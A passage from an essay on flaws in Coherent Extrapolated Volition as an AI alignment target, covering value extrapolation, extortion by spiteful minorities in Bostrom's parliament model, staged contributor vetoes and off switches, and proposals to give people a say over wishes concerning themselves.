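Arbital's procedure has no such requirement, but its two extrapolations could still share a flaw. Suppose Everyone-CEV has a 10% chance of being horrible, and the contributors have a 10% chance of failing to notice if it is. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected horrible outcome is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a mistaken assumption that both makes Everyone-CEV horrible and keeps the contributors from noticing, the chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Making the contributors more perceptive in other respects would not bring it below 5%.

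### Is there one right way to extrapolate a person?

Carlsmith explains why it is harder to find out what a human really values than to do the same for an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. One can give the robot more knowledge and check that the slot hasn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions. Idealising a person therefore means settling what their values are as well as giving them more knowledge, so nobody can test the method by checking whether it kept the values the same.

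More information may not settle them either. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but once converted, he would think he had learned something. The contributors might accept the slaveowners' future if the AI counts reading the novel as "knowing more", and refuse it otherwise. The order in which someone reads and experiences things could matter as well.

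Adding more checks does not obviously help. One could define a person's values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving each step. Carlsmith asks why one shouldn't instead use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of supervisors.

He also replies that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. People who can't agree on a voting procedure can still reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. This helps the contributors' vote more than it helps CEV, because the voters only have to recognise a horror. Twenty methods of extrapolating the contributors might lead to twenty different ideal futures, yet nineteen of the methods might still produce voters who reject slavery. But such agreement is good evidence only if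 the methods don't share an assumption like the one behind the Extrapolated Thing.

Builders could also extrapolate less, but this would leave the contributors more ignorant. Carlsmith is inclined to trust an imaginary "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere and see the effects of his actions but is not much smarter than he is, partly because he can understand it. He is less confident in a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which might want to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons it could not explain to him. A commenter suggested idealising people in small steps, with each version approving the next, but thought this would stop being useful once the most obvious problems were fixed.

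### What a spiteful 1% can demand

The flaw that Yudkowsky conceded concerns how CEV combines people once it has extrapolated them. Delegates in Bostrom's parliament bargain under the threat of a random draw for sole ruler, although the AI never holds the draw. A spiteful 1% can make that draw worse than nothing for everyone else, and other numbers show how sensitive the result is:

| Share who would create hell | Badness of hell, if heaven is worth 1 | Value of the draw to everyone else |
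|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | +0.495 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −0.001 |

The others will accept any settlement that is better for them than the draw. In the first row, they would give up about half of heaven. In the third, they would accept guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good.

The third row is close to the original example in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. In that example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible torture. The heretics' delegates vote for a lesser punishment to avoid even a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be dreadful, as long as a superintelligence can think of something far worse.

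It is uncertain how common such people are. One commenter thought true fanatics were too rare to matter, and added that minds designed for welfare might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, 1% of spiteful people would lower the value of the draw only to 0.98. Another commenter quoted survey figures in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. People can agree with such a statement without having to act on it, and many of them would presumably change their minds on reflection. But if even 1% of all people still held this view, the threat would work if hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

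A tiny detail of the extrapolation could also decide who benefits. Cederborg adds a second, slightly larger group of fanatics with two conflicting holy laws. One forbids them to negotiate with heretics, and the other requires them to do whatever is necessary to raise their children in the faith. If the AI extrapolates them as willing to negotiate, their religion shapes the universe, and otherwise the first group's does.

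In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky measures hell and heaven "compared to nothing", which suggests a different starting point for the bargaining, where the AI runs nothing if the delegates fail to agree. That outcome is worth 0 to everyone. In the third row, the value of the worst settlement the others would accept then rises from −9.01 to 0. The fanatics also lose their 1% chance of getting the hell they want, so they can no longer trade it for something else.

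Under the new baseline, a single person can block everything if everyone has to agree. One proposal in discussions of Cederborg's work would allow only changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. Cederborg replied that some believers would think an AI wicked if it let heretics go unpunished, and would rather have no AI at all. With just one such believer among billions, and one heretic who objects to punishment, the AI could do nothing, which is safe but means CEV never runs. Dropping the need for general agreement might let a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

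The staged check could catch the extortion if the contributors found the result intolerable. But fanatics who love their fellow believers might pass the lenient filter and extort Fallback-CEV too. The contributors would then have to refuse again.

The builders' own vote could repeat the flaw if they combined their votes by the same rule. In a project with 50 equally weighted contributors, each has 2% of the vote. If 1% of people are spiteful in this way and the contributors are a random sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is spiteful. A spiteful contributor could not order a hell, because he may only vote yes or no. But suppose Everyone-CEV is already a hell, worth −100 to the other 49, and a shutdown is worth 0. A random draw would give him a 2% chance of letting the hell through, an average loss of 2 points for the others. To get him to agree to a refusal, they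 might promise to approve a Fallback-CEV worth −1 to them, which they should also refuse.

The rule that contributors may not treat Fallback-CEV as a better alternative might prevent this trade. Builders could avoid the problem more simply by dropping the random draw and letting a proposal pass only if it gets most of the voting weight.

Cederborg dates the Arbital entry to 2016, so the parliamentary proposal stood for about seven years before Yudkowsky conceded the flaw in the 2023 note. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably notice the flaw, possibly including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

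### Whom the check protects

Someone outside the project has no vote in the staged check. Cederborg calls this person Bill and asks what he gains if an extrapolated Steve can shut the AI down. Steve might save Bill from a bug, or might agree with him that the AI's goal is bad. But Bill has no special connection to Steve's extrapolated self, and nothing guarantees that they will object to the same things.

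Cederborg thinks the switch could make Bill's position worse. He compares it to brakes, which could help a driver avoid every crash on the way to a place where something much worse happens. If the switch catches technical mistakes, the builders can keep going until they have an AI that works exactly as designed and has a goal that is terrible for Bill. So he doubts the switch is good for Bill on balance unless Bill also has some influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts.

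This seems too pessimistic if the contributors are ordinary decent people and the danger is torture, because most of them would be horrified on Bill's behalf. The vote protects him less well from smaller harms. Suppose the contributors value a future at +30 for their own lives and subtract 20 out of concern for how it treats outsiders. That future passes with +10, however much the outsiders hate it.

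None of this is an argument against having a switch. Cederborg compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. Suppose builders without a switch would launch only if the risk of a horrible result was at most 1%. With a switch that stops 90% of horrible results, they might accept a 20% risk. A horrible result would then get through 2% of the time, twice the maximum risk without the switch.

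Cederborg wants builders to study possible goals for an AI as well as add safeguards. He and Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that almost nobody does this, and that people who are good at making an AI pursue a goal may not be good at judging the goal. Leaving the analysis to AI assistants might not work either, because people could accidentally commit to a goal by building assistants that are helpful enough. Cederborg doesn't present the analysis as a substitute for an off switch, since it may not find every flaw in time.

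### A say over wishes about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that the heretics are in trouble because billions of other people decide which wishes the AI adopts about Steve. He proposes counting such a wish only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of it. A fanatic's wish to torture Steve meets neither condition, so the heretics would no longer have to make concessions to prevent it. If a future designed by the fanatics without the torture were worth 0 to everyone else, the random draw in the 1% example would be worth +0.99 to them instead of −0.01.

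He thinks the lack of such influence affects every AI that does what a group wants, and that no version of humanity's CEV can avoid it. The rule would therefore replace CEV with something else. He calls such influence necessary but far from sufficient.

One reader asked why builders shouldn't exclude fanatics, who are so unpopular that few people would fight to keep them in. Cederborg answered that people can be sadists without being religious, and that the parliament would still give the most influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others. Another reader suggested that people could have the AI erase all knowledge of them from other people's minds. But Cederborg's fanatics object to any heretic going unpunished, even if they don't know who the heretic is.

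A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* thought the danger unlikely, because builders would find it easier to make an AI that follows instructions and would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg hoped this was right. But an AI that served only its builders might be no safer for Bill.

An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul, and the builders would have to decide whether the rule counts this as concern for Steve's well-being. The rule might also protect people who harm others. Carol's wish to stop Bob from hurting his artificial servants is partly a wish about Bob, but it doesn't express concern for him and he wouldn't approve of it. The AI would therefore ignore Carol if it treated her wish as being about Bob, though it might listen to her if it treated the wish as being about the servants.

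The AI also has to predict what Steve would approve of. If its method is wrong about what Steve is, the approval it predicts could be the Extrapolated Thing's instead of his.
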